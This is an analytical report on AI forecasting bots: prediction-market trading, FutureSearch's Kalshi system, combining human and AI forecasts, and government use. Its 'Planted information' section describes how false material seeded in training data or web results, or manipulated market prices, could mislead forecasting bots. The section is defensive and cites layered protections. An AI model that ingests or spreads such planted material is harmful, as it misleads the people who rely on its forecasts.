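stake = (p − c) / (1 − c)

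Here the stake is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20% of the trader's capital. Each win then adds 20% to that capital and each loss removes 20%, which gives growth of about 2% per bet.

Trading costs remove much of this gain. A buyer usually pays a little more than the displayed price and may also pay a fee. If these costs add 4 cents, the average profit falls to 6 cents, the Kelly stake to 13% and the growth to 0.7% per bet. These costs equal two-fifths of the expected profit but remove almost two-thirds of the growth.

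Forecast errors can do even more damage. In every row of the next table, the trader believes the chance is 60% and uses the Kelly rule to set the stake.

| True chance | Growth per bet, no costs | Growth per bet, 4 cents of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.0% | +0.7% |
| 55% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| 52% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −1.7% |

If the true chance is 55%, the contract is still 5 cents too cheap, but the trader's capital doesn't grow because the stake is twice as large as it should be. Staking only 10% would be safer, and before costs, capital would still grow by 1.5% per bet if the forecast was right and by 0.5% if the true chance was 55%.

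The rule also assumes that the trader can buy as much as they want at the same price. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 50 cents, 1,000 at 55 cents and the rest at 60 cents or more. Under the rule, a trader with $100,000 would stake $20,000, but they can spend only $1,050 before the price reaches 60 cents. Their expected profit is $150, and having more capital would not increase it.

### Information that is not in the price

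A bot that trades wherever it disagrees most with the price will trade on many of its worst mistakes. Alur and colleagues measured how much weight to give the AIA Forecaster when it disagrees with the market. They had it forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, each as of five different dates. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111, better than the AI's 0.126. A blend of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone, and the best blend gave the AI about a third of the weight.

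If the same weight applied to the 50-cent contract, a bot's forecast of 60% would justify a probability of only about 53%. The expected profit would be 3 cents instead of 10, less than the 4 cents of costs.

Larger disagreements could still be worth trading. If the blend was well calibrated, it typically differed from the price by about 7 percentage points, the square root of its 0.005 improvement in Brier score. That would leave some profit after trading costs, which Alur and colleagues did not include. But the 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 12% to 47%, and even that may be too narrow, since the 1,610 forecasts covered only 322 markets.

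In the test on 64 live markets, the AIA Forecaster had no access to prices and scored 0.100, slightly better than the market's 0.111, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

In a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, a less encouraging result for traders. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran the system on past decisions and took precautions to keep it from knowing the results. In its reasoning about the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and from CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

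The two results are compatible. A bot that matches the market's accuracy by repeating the market price gives traders no reason to buy or sell, but a less accurate bot can be useful for trading if it finds something they missed.

Mistakes are also unusually hard to find in forecasts of Fed decisions. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a working paper which found that the outcome Kalshi traders considered most likely happened at every meeting from 2022 to mid-2025. The probabilities could still be more accurate. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. A trader who shared the superforecasters' certainty about a cut in September 2025 could have bought a contract for about 92 cents and made 8 cents before costs.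 The AI test covered only about a dozen meetings, too few to detect a small advantage for either the AI or the market.

### FutureSearch's Kalshi system

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and research, has published a program that looks for mispriced contracts on Kalshi. It works in five steps:

1. The program collects Kalshi's roughly 3,500 open events, ranks them by trading volume and takes up to two contracts from each of the largest. It drops contracts priced below 3% or above 97%, and those due to resolve within ten days, when insiders and close observers have the biggest advantage.
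2. A language model screens the remaining contracts for about one cent each. It rejects questions whose answers insiders probably know, such as the winner of a reality show filmed months ago, and those where a bettor could cause the outcome. It also rejects sports and cryptocurrency, where specialist traders have better data.
3. Six research agents search the web. One establishes the current situation. The others then look for base rates, key factors, the views of experts and other markets, the best case for buying "yes" and the best case for buying "no".
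4. Google's Gemini and two separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus read the research, and each gives a probability. The program takes the median.
5. The program subtracts the market price from the median and lists the largest gaps first.

The research and forecasts cost about 60 cents per question, or roughly $90 for the 153 questions in the February 26, 2026 run. Stronger models cost more, and FutureSearch has since put the newest ones at over $3 per forecast at their highest settings.

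Two of the three runs use Claude Opus, so if both make the same mistake, the Gemini run cannot correct it. On whether xAI would have a top-ranked AI model during 2026, the Gemini run gave 62% and the Claude runs gave 78% and 82%, so the final forecast was the median, 78%. The market price was 50%.

Some of the largest gaps look more like errors than opportunities. The biggest was on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. The bot gave this a 45% chance, while the market price was 6%. Only two days were left in the month, and traders could count the launches so far. The bot also gave a 10% chance that the US would take control of part of Greenland before January 2027, while the market price was 41%. The same list included an almost identically worded contract priced at 15%. If the terms had been the same, anyone could have profited from the difference without forecasting,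 so the 41% price probably reflected different fine print or was out of date.

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 account that traded on these forecasts. The simulation checked how many contracts were on offer at each price. It divided the money equally among 24 contracts and bought only where the forecast differed from the market price by at least 2 percentage points and the expected return was high enough for the time the money would be tied up.

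Betting equal amounts was a sensible precaution. Under the Kelly rule, the stake on the Greenland contract would have been 76% of the account, assuming the bot's forecast was right. Giving the forecast only a third of the weight would have reduced the stake to about 25%.

The simulation could invest only about half the money because too few contracts were available at acceptable prices. It completely filled eight of the 24 positions. On the SpaceX question, where the gap was largest, it could spend only $60.

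Four of the positions, worth almost a third of the money invested, were also bets on the same outcome, that Jasmine Crockett would beat James Talarico in the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Texas. The bot gave Crockett a 47% chance and Talarico 63%, which add up to 110%. If Talarico's 63% was right, Crockett's chance was at most 37%, which is 7 points above the market price of 30% instead of 17.

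FutureSearch planned to rerun the program weekly and hoped for a clear result within a month or two. Its account explains how such a system works and lists the opening positions, but it gives no profit or loss, so it doesn't show whether the system makes money.

### The stock-market claim

FutureSearch reports a profit for a different system, though again only on paper. *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that on August 5, 2025, FutureSearch forecast the revenues, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500. It then built a portfolio that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued, with the bets balanced within each industry. By May 2026, the portfolio had beaten the index, with an annualised alpha (the return that general market movements do not explain) of 21%.

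The company also reports a Sharpe ratio, which measures a portfolio's return relative to its volatility, of 3.1. If FutureSearch chose this portfolio in advance and tried no others, luck alone would produce a ratio this high over nine months less than 1% of the time. But the figures are the company's own, and a paper portfolio can omit the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to bet against them.

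Nine months is also a short test for this method. FutureSearch argues that its advantage is in predicting cash flows over many years, and that short-term prices depend on market psychology that baffles even the best hedge funds. A good nine-month result could come from something other than accurate long-term forecasts. FutureSearch says one analysis of the index costs at least $10,000, and it no longer actively updates the tool.

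### How much money there is to win

The Preseen founder did not expect to repeat his Kalshi profits, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that people with similar systems had begun to compete with him for the rest. Multiplying his money by the same factor again would have given him about $200 billion, far more than anyone could win on the exchange.

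The size of the markets supports his point. The head of FutureSearch, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), estimates that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting. The markets on Kalshi and Polymarket whose forecasts the author judged could be useful to anyone besides bettors had a combined volume of about $466 million a month. Their average volume was $1 million per market, but the median was only $42,000.

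Suppose a bot accounts for 5% of the trading in a market and makes 5 cents for every dollar it trades. In the median market, it would earn $105. Across all the useful markets, it would earn about $1.2 million a month. Most of that would have to come from a few very large markets, where pricing mistakes are probably rarer. If every market were the size of the median one, the total would be about $49,000 a month.

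These profits would be enough for a two-person company but small for a hedge fund. They would also shrink as more bots entered, because the first bot to find a mispriced contract moves the price. Forecasting costs matter more in small markets. On a $60 position with an expected return of 5%, a $3 forecast uses up the whole expected profit.

### More accurate prices

Competition between bots could help people who read the prices, even though it hurts the bots' owners. Bots make money by buying contracts that are too cheap and selling those that are too expensive, which moves prices towards the bots' forecasts. If the forecasts are good, prices become more accurate.

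The gain could be greatest in markets that few people trade. Kalshi's early markets on Covid-19 averaged only $8,000 in volume, according to Asterisk. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week, which they did. Flahavan suggests in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that bots could act as market makers for such questions, offering both to buy and to sell so that other people always have someone to trade with. Flahavan built a forecasting app that costs between $0.20 and $2.00 per forecast, cheap enough to give an initial price on almost any topic.

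A bot that forecasts well can still lose a lot of money as a market maker if it reacts slowly to news. Suppose a bot offers to buy at 45 cents and sell at 55, and news raises the true chance to 90%. Anyone who buys before the bot reacts gains 35 cents at its expense. If the bot earns 5 cents on an ordinary trade, it needs seven such trades to recover the loss. Flahavan found that the app reacted more slowly than Polymarket to news about a possible fall of the Iranian government. A few hours before a British police chief retired, the app gave him a 27% chance of resigning. These results come from one simple app, so they are weak evidence about the fastest commercial bots.

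Bots have not yet clearly made prices more accurate. An analysis in Asterisk, using data up to March 2026, found that useful markets improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The analysis did not measure bots' share of trading, and its author sells AI forecasts that compete with market prices. The author expects that people will eventually ask chatbots about the future instead of looking up prices.

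### Amateurs and copied forecasts

Before fees, every dollar one trader wins on a prediction market is a dollar another loses. Alexander expects that if bots keep improving, skilled humans will stop making money and bots will compete with one another for the money sports fans lose. Bots would add to a disadvantage amateurs already have. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi actively recruits hedge funds and quantitative trading firms as market makers.

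If amateurs stopped trading, the bots would lose their main source of profit, and their owners would have less reason to pay for research. Prices could then become less accurate again, unless someone paid for the forecasts in another way. Casual sports bettors may keep betting for fun, but their money does little to make markets on tariffs or wars more accurate.

Bots that combine the market price with their own estimates create a different problem. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a language model, without seeing the price, estimates the chance at 80%. A bot that gives this estimate one-third of the weight and the price two-thirds would buy until the price reached 60 cents. A second bot running the same model would start from 60 and push the price to 67, and a third would push it to 71. Each bot treats the previous bot's trade as independent information, though no new evidence has been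 found. As more bots trade, the price approaches the model's original estimate of 80%, even though 60% was the best forecast.

Bots could avoid this by recording which trades came from similar systems, but traders on an exchange are usually anonymous. Using different models and sources would help more. The risk is real because several of the best-documented systems read market prices, including the one in the Financial Times test and Cassi's system on ForecastBench.

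### Manipulation and regulation

A bot that reads prices is also easier to mislead. Someone could push up the price in a thin market, wait for bots to follow and then sell to them. False news reports could similarly mislead bots that search the web.

Insider trading is a more familiar danger, and Landymore (2026) describes it as rampant on Polymarket in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. Insiders' trades can make prices more accurate, but they take money from everyone who relies on public information, including bots. FutureSearch uses its first screen to try to avoid these losses.

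The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the main US regulator of prediction markets. It told exchanges to deal with the risk of manipulation before listing contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. One person can decide the outcome of such a contract, so even an excellent forecaster can lose to someone who knows that person's plans.

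In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a new procedure for deciding which contracts are against the public interest. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) reports that the agency approved a final rule on December 4, replacing blanket bans with a two-step test. A day earlier, the agency had proposed strict limits on advertising to retail customers. CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* reports that the city is separately investigating four prediction markets over claims that they use deceptive marketing and target young adults.

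Limits on advertising could protect amateurs from better-equipped opponents, and would reduce the money available for bots to win. State restrictions can also limit the size of the markets. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes a proposal to confirm that only the CFTC can regulate these contracts, which would prevent such restrictions.

*CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect information on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. This may be the change most relevant to bots. It should make it easier to link accounts that belong to the same person and to investigate suspicious trades, but it would not reveal whether a hundred unrelated traders were all following the same language model.

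## Human forecasters, forecasting firms and government users

A company or government that wants a forecast can use a market price, hire a team of superforecasters or ask a bot. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* quotes a *Time* article that puts the cost at up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single question. FutureSearch's bot forecast about the common cold took five minutes and cost $8.

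### What the money buys

A $10,000 panel costs as much as 1,250 forecasts at $8 each. Part of the panel's fee pays for work that comes before the forecast. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the client has to find a company that employs superforecasters, discuss at length what the question means, wait for the research and then persuade colleagues to take the answer seriously. Discussing the wording is useful. On the question about colds, only the human superforecaster gave a range to allow for the ambiguous wording.

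Bots can also explain their forecasts. FutureSearch's bot gave reasons for its 7% forecast and suggested follow-up questions, such as whether colds would fall by a quarter by 2035. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Asterisk adds that people want histories, narratives and the chance to ask further questions. A customer could ask a bot about ten plans under five scenarios for about $400, though bots have a weaker record on such conditional questions.

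In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that people who buy a forecast miss part of the benefit of making one. He compares this to having a language model write an essay, which spares the user the thinking that drafting requires. A good planning exercise makes experts and decision makers work through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. But a client who only reads an outside panel's report misses these benefits too, because they come from having the client's own staff make forecasts, which staff can do with or without a bot.

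### How forecasters have responded

De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he had changed his mind and was working with Preseen. He still thinks the bots sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make, but people make the same mistakes. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision the bots still need.

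In July, Alexander compared Ben Shindel and MarcosO, the leading humans in the Cup, to John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who beat a steam drill and then died. Unlike Henry, humans in the Cup may use AI themselves. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis.

Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI has matched its superforecasters. It uses AI to write questions and reports but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients, and it argues that superforecasters and AI work best together. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells superforecasters' time. The view could still be right, because a forecaster who is no better than a bot can improve the bot's forecast if the two make different mistakes.

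### Combining human and AI forecasts

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested whether four openly available language models, without web search, could improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical methods on 4,974 resolved questions. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the existing score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

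A simplified case shows how a weaker forecaster can help. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 similar events a 70% chance, a model gives each 55%, and 65 of them happen. The crowd is closer to the truth, but a forecast one-third of the way from the crowd to the model is exactly right:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Crowd, 70% | 0.2300 |
| Model, 55% | 0.2375 |
| Combination, 65% | 0.2275 |

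The best weight for the model depends on how its disagreements with the crowd relate to the crowd's errors:

weight = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

Here d is the model's forecast minus the crowd's, and e is the crowd's forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, d is always −0.15 and e averages 0.05, so the weight is 0.0075 / 0.0225, or one-third. If 75 of the events had happened, the weight would have been negative, and the best combination would have moved the crowd's forecast away from the model's.

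A forecasting firm therefore needs a record of past questions to work out how much weight to give the models. Tiwari and colleagues' program used the existing forecast unchanged until it had at least 150 resolved questions to learn from. The models helped less where the market or crowd was large, so they would probably add less to a big crowd's forecast than to a small panel's.

In a separate comparison, combining a model's forecast with an existing one helped about half as much when the model was given the existing forecast before making its own. The benefit probably also shrinks when people see a bot's forecast first. A firm could avoid this by having the panel and the bot forecast separately, then combining the results.

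Most people who use AI work with it more informally. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast live Polymarket questions in teams of three. Only some teams could use a language model. Each person submitted their own forecast, and Ming later grouped the people with AI by how they had used it. The table shows their Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

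| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Language models alone | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged 13.6, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. Only the nine who reasoned back and forth with a model did better than the models alone. These nine scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view. Those who asked the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, apparently because they used it to confirm what they already thought.

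These results are weak evidence about cause because Ming grouped people by how they behaved instead of assigning them a method. The best group's score was also close to the market's, and the paper does not describe any measure to keep participants from looking up the market price. Superforecasters might use AI much better than untrained volunteers. But the study is a good reason to doubt that putting a person in charge of a bot automatically improves its forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) makes the related point that careless use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of consulting people with different views.

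### Bots beside political scientists

Bright Line Watch has published forecasts by people and bots on the same questions. The questions come from its Democracy Threat Index, a Metaculus tournament with a $10,000 prize pool that covers 39 possible threats to American democracy in two periods, 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) compares the Metaculus community's forecasts with those of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch also has forecasts on six of the questions from its July survey of 568 political scientists.

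On August 19, Mantic's bot was fifth in the summer Cup, FutureSearch's was sixth and Preseen's was eighth. Preseen's bot had recovered from a poor start to the season.

The largest disagreements on the 2025–2026 questions were about whether something had already happened:

| Question | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a senior military leader join a campaign or take a civilian executive post? | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | resolved yes |
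| Would an agency award a firm $100 million after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president? | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | resolved yes |
| Would a state lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics? | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | still open |
| Would the administration alter or delay a major economic statistic? | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | still open |
| Would the executive branch tell police not to enforce a court order? | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | still open |
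| Would the Justice Department announce a case against a leading opposition figure? | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | still open |

On the first question, Preseen and FutureSearch found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. That met the criteria, but the Metaculus community still gave the event a 7% chance when the question resolved. On the second, FutureSearch cited a Homeland Security contract awarded to the GEO Group after it donated to a political group linked to President Trump. The two bots also cited past mergers that led Metaculus to annul another question because its criteria misstated which agencies approve mergers.

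In the other four cases, Bright Line Watch decided that the bots' evidence did not justify asking Metaculus to resolve the question. The bots were right, or at least useful, on three of the seven questions where they judged that the evidence called for a decision. Anyone relying on them alone would have believed several things that had not happened, although the community missed two that had. Having bots search widely for evidence and people decide whether it meets the criteria is a more promising division of labour than the ones in Ming's study.

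The community and the bots mostly agreed on the questions about 2027–2028, a period that had not yet begun. The correlation between the community's forecasts and the median bot's was 0.88, compared with 0.30 on the 2025–2026 questions. Individual bots still differed a lot. Preseen gave a 27% chance that two or more judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder by non-state actors, while Mantic gave 50% and FutureSearch 87%. The length of their explanations also varied, averaging 1,513 words per forecast for Preseen, 404 for FutureSearch and 220 for Mantic.

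The political scientists' forecasts were closer to the bots' than their reputation for pessimism might suggest. Bright Line Watch adjusts their forecasts using the record of earlier surveys, in which they were too pessimistic. Their adjusted forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, while the bots gave 26–42%. On whether a leading opposition figure would face charges after a new investigation in 2027–2028, the experts' overall estimate was 39%, Preseen's was 34% and FutureSearch's was 36%. Agreement does not show that any of them is accurate, and the answers will not be known for years.

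### Intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies were testing forecasting methods long before language models could forecast. Their research agency, IARPA, ran the tournaments in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters, and the agencies also set up an internal prediction market. Both produced more accurate forecasts than traditional analysis, but finished intelligence reports cited them only about twice a year. The internal market has closed. British government analysts have also tried prediction markets, according to Asterisk, which describes all such trials as small.

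This history suggests that accuracy was not the main obstacle. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasts into the structured techniques that analysts already use to organise and test their reasoning. When a crowd's or bot's probability arrives separately from that work, analysts can easily leave it out of a report.

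Bots could remove another obstacle, the number of questions an agency has to follow. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directed a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, told *Time* in 2025 that human forecasters would need months to make first forecasts on all the topics and regions RAND tracks, and would then have to keep updating them. If an agency followed 300 questions, one round of human forecasts at $10,000 per question would cost $3 million. At $8 per forecast, a bot could update all 300 every week for about $125,000 a year.

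Human forecasters update slowly. For example, on a RAND question about AI and cyberattacks that was open from December 2025 to July 2026, 67 people made 327 forecasts, which is about five each, or one every 40 days if everyone took part throughout. RAND (2025) said in May 2025 that it wanted its forecasting programme to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The programme has since ended, and RAND keeps the website as an archive.

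No defence or intelligence agency has publicly confirmed that it relied on forecasting bots in 2026, though agencies may be using them in secret. The National Security Agency wants AI to help analysts search large amounts of data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), but that is a different task from estimating what will happen next. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a proposal for using language models in US intelligence, describes their use for forecasting as largely unrealised.

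If officials do adopt AI forecasts, they will have to decide how much to let them determine decisions. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told a 2026 conference that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what follows, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Alexander expects defence analysts to cite AI forecasts when they promote a new fighter jet. Bots have given probabilities as far apart as 27% and 87% on the same question, so even under Kayyem's rule, an analyst could consult several and present the one that helps their case. An agency could prevent this by choosing its bots and writing its questions before anyone sees a forecast.

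### Planted information

A hostile government could mislead a bot without breaking into it. According to INSS, an Israeli security research institute, putting false material where AI systems are likely to collect it may be enough. False material in a model's training data could affect many later forecasts. If a bot finds the material during a search, the damage is limited to the question at hand but may come at a critical time.

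A planted story does more damage if a bot finds it in several reports and counts each as separate evidence. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, illustrates the danger with an imagined ceasefire. People might ask whether the reports were out of date or came from the same source, but systems that pass information directly to one another may lack that check.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* identifies topics with little credible coverage as the most vulnerable, because false material has less to compete with. This is a problem for forecasting bots, whose advantage over people may be largest on obscure questions that require tedious research. Bots that read official records instead of news articles would be harder for outsiders to manipulate, but a government can falsify its own records.

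INSS concludes that no single defence is reliable and recommends several layers, including checks on where data came from and continuous monitoring. Human review could be one layer, but it would quickly use up the time that bots save. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 weekly forecasts would take 50 hours. Reviewing only forecasts that moved sharply would take much less time but would miss false information that shifted a forecast gradually. Bots that read market prices face a similar risk if those prices are manipulated.

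### Rivals with the same forecasts

A government gains less from a good forecast if its rivals can buy the same one. A country planning a surprise attack could also ask a bot how likely the attack looked from public evidence, change its preparations, and repeat this until the probability fell. If it knew that Preseen's system tracked diplomats' flights, for example, it could leave its diplomats where they were.

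The differences between the bots in Bright Line Watch's collection offer some protection, since a rival could not infer one system's forecast from another's. An agency could also give its bot secret information that a commercial system does not have. Neither would help much against a rival that had learned to avoid leaving evidence. Shared forecasts could also be useful, because if both sides saw the same low chance of winning a war, they would have more reason to negotiate.

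Alexander raises the opposite possibility, that governments might force their countries' AI systems to favour official views, leaving rival countries with different forecasts. He suggests letting the systems trade against each other on prediction markets, where biased ones would lose money. That would work best for public questions that resolve soon, and would not help with secret questions or questions about the effects of a policy that nobody adopts.

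### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. He is uneasy about highly accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

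A forecast can have this effect even if the forecaster doesn't intend it. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run on its deposits if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.8 points to that chance by frightening customers. A published forecast of 5% would be too low, because it would raise the chance to 9%. The only accurate forecast would be 25%, because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25, and publishing it would make a run five times as likely as it would be with no forecast.

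A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of happening without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point because the target prepares. Publishing a forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%. The forecast would probably score poorly even though it halved the risk.

Keeping forecasts private would avoid some of these effects, but it would help less if each of a bank's customers could get a forecast from a bot for a few dollars. In the case of the attack, a government could ask for two forecasts, one assuming it strengthens its defences and one assuming it doesn't. It could then score only the forecast for the course it chose, so a successful warning would not count as a mistake. This requires bots to be good at conditional forecasts, but Bright Line Watch found that FutureSearch's bot failed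 to apply the stated condition in at least one of its explanations.

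## What commentators concluded and whether forecasting skill has a ceiling

Before the Summer 2026 Cup ended, most commentators had concluded that forecasting bots were close to the best humans. They disagreed about how much the contests proved and whether bots would stop near the human level or far surpass it.

### Before the win

Ross Andersen's *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Making Predictions*, published in The Atlantic in February 2026, described Mantic's first two Cups. Shevlane said he had worried that the bot's eighth place came from lucky guesses, until a new version came fourth. Andersen thought AI might soon predict human affairs better than people do.

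Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, thought the news was even bigger than The Atlantic had suggested, because anyone with an internet connection might soon get elite forecasts almost free. He expected good questions to become more valuable as answers got cheaper. If someone had asked a forecaster on September 1, 2001, about the chance of a major terrorist attack in the United States, the forecaster would have given a low probability, but the question itself would have drawn attention to a danger few people had in mind.

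In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the contest between humans and bots a "statistical dead heat". If forced to guess, Alexander would have put bots very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead in everything else.

Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, argued in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that claims that AI had surpassed superforecasters were still hypotheses, because nobody had given both the same questions under the same rules. He did not accept Metaculus's Pro forecasters as a substitute for superforecasters. His company considers people for certification only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, and those it certifies then work in teams. But Metaculus also selects its Pros for their records, so the difference is a weak reason to set aside tests that compare AI with them.

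The journalist Kevin Roose was more impressed. On the podcast Hard Fork, he called it "quite interesting and profound" that AI systems were "in some cases" better than humans at prediction. Metaculus publicised his remarks on August 10. If "humans" means people in general, his claim is modest, because Mantic's bot had been beating most Cup entrants for a year.

De Neufville regarded the tournaments as exhibition matches, but he wrote on August 22 that it was no longer easy to dismiss the bots. He also thought they were not close to their own ceiling, because some of their flaws, such as trouble reading certain web pages, looked easy to fix.

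### After the win

Harford published his commentary on his own site on October 15, a month after the win, but it was about ForecastBench, not the Cup. On ForecastBench's overall index, 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfection. The best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, effectively tying with superforecasters at 68.9. Harford found these scores far more impressive than those of ordinary people (62.8) and general-purpose language models (just over 61). He considered the lower scores much closer to guesswork than to perfection.

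By November 19, Alexander had gone from describing a tie to saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. He expected general-purpose models to match top humans by the end of 2026 and had begun asking how well bots handle other kinds of forecast.

### The argument for a ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in April 2025 that forecasting bots would not become much better than people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation and human brains are slow. Most real-world tasks do not depend on speed in this way, so they expect AI to far outperform people in only a few.

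They add that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because chance plays a large part in the outcome. They believe trained people are already near that limit in forecasting, so they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans on geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

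Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making the prediction precise takes care. For example, people are often poorly calibrated, and a bot could gain an advantage just by being better calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor do not know how much to allow for this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument would partly survive if the prediction failed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say the core of their thesis is that AI affects society through deployment, which gives people many chances to shape the results. But they also argued in their original essay that AI will be easier to control if it is not much more capable than people who use AI. A bot that clearly beat teams of skilled forecasters would weaken that second argument.

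### What irreducible error looks like

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has a logarithmic loss of 0.357 if it happens and 1.204 if it does not. The expected loss is:

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611

No other forecast has a lower expected loss, so even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid this loss without more information. A forecaster who says 65% has an expected loss only 0.006 higher. The table multiplies the extra loss by 100 to convert it to Cup points. The last column shows roughly how many independent questions of this kind are needed for the expected gap to be statistically significant.

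| Forecast | Expected loss | Extra loss in Cup points | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6109 | 0 | – |
| 65% | 0.6165 | 0.6 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 0.6325 | 2.2 | 340 |
| 50% | 0.6931 | 8.2 | 90 |

The Cup has about 150 questions a year, so it would take almost nine years to distinguish the perfect forecaster from the one who says 65%. If top humans typically make errors of that size, a perfect bot could still look no better than they do. A tie between bots and Pros is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling, because both could be near the limit or well short of it by about the same distance.

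The superforecasters' score of 68.9 on ForecastBench's index could be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how uncertain the questions are. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event would fall short of a perfect score, getting 54 if each probability were 70% and 70 if each were 90%.

### The true chance depends on what the forecaster knows

The 70% in the example is the best forecast from a given body of information, and more information can change it.

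Suppose people who follow the news can only give each of a set of events a 70% chance, but official records show that half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Someone who reads the records can expect an average loss of 0.509 instead of 0.611, a gain of 10 Cup points per question. That is about 18 times the gain from correcting a forecast of 65% to 70%. The advantage from reading the records would become statistically significant after about 64 questions, little more than one season.

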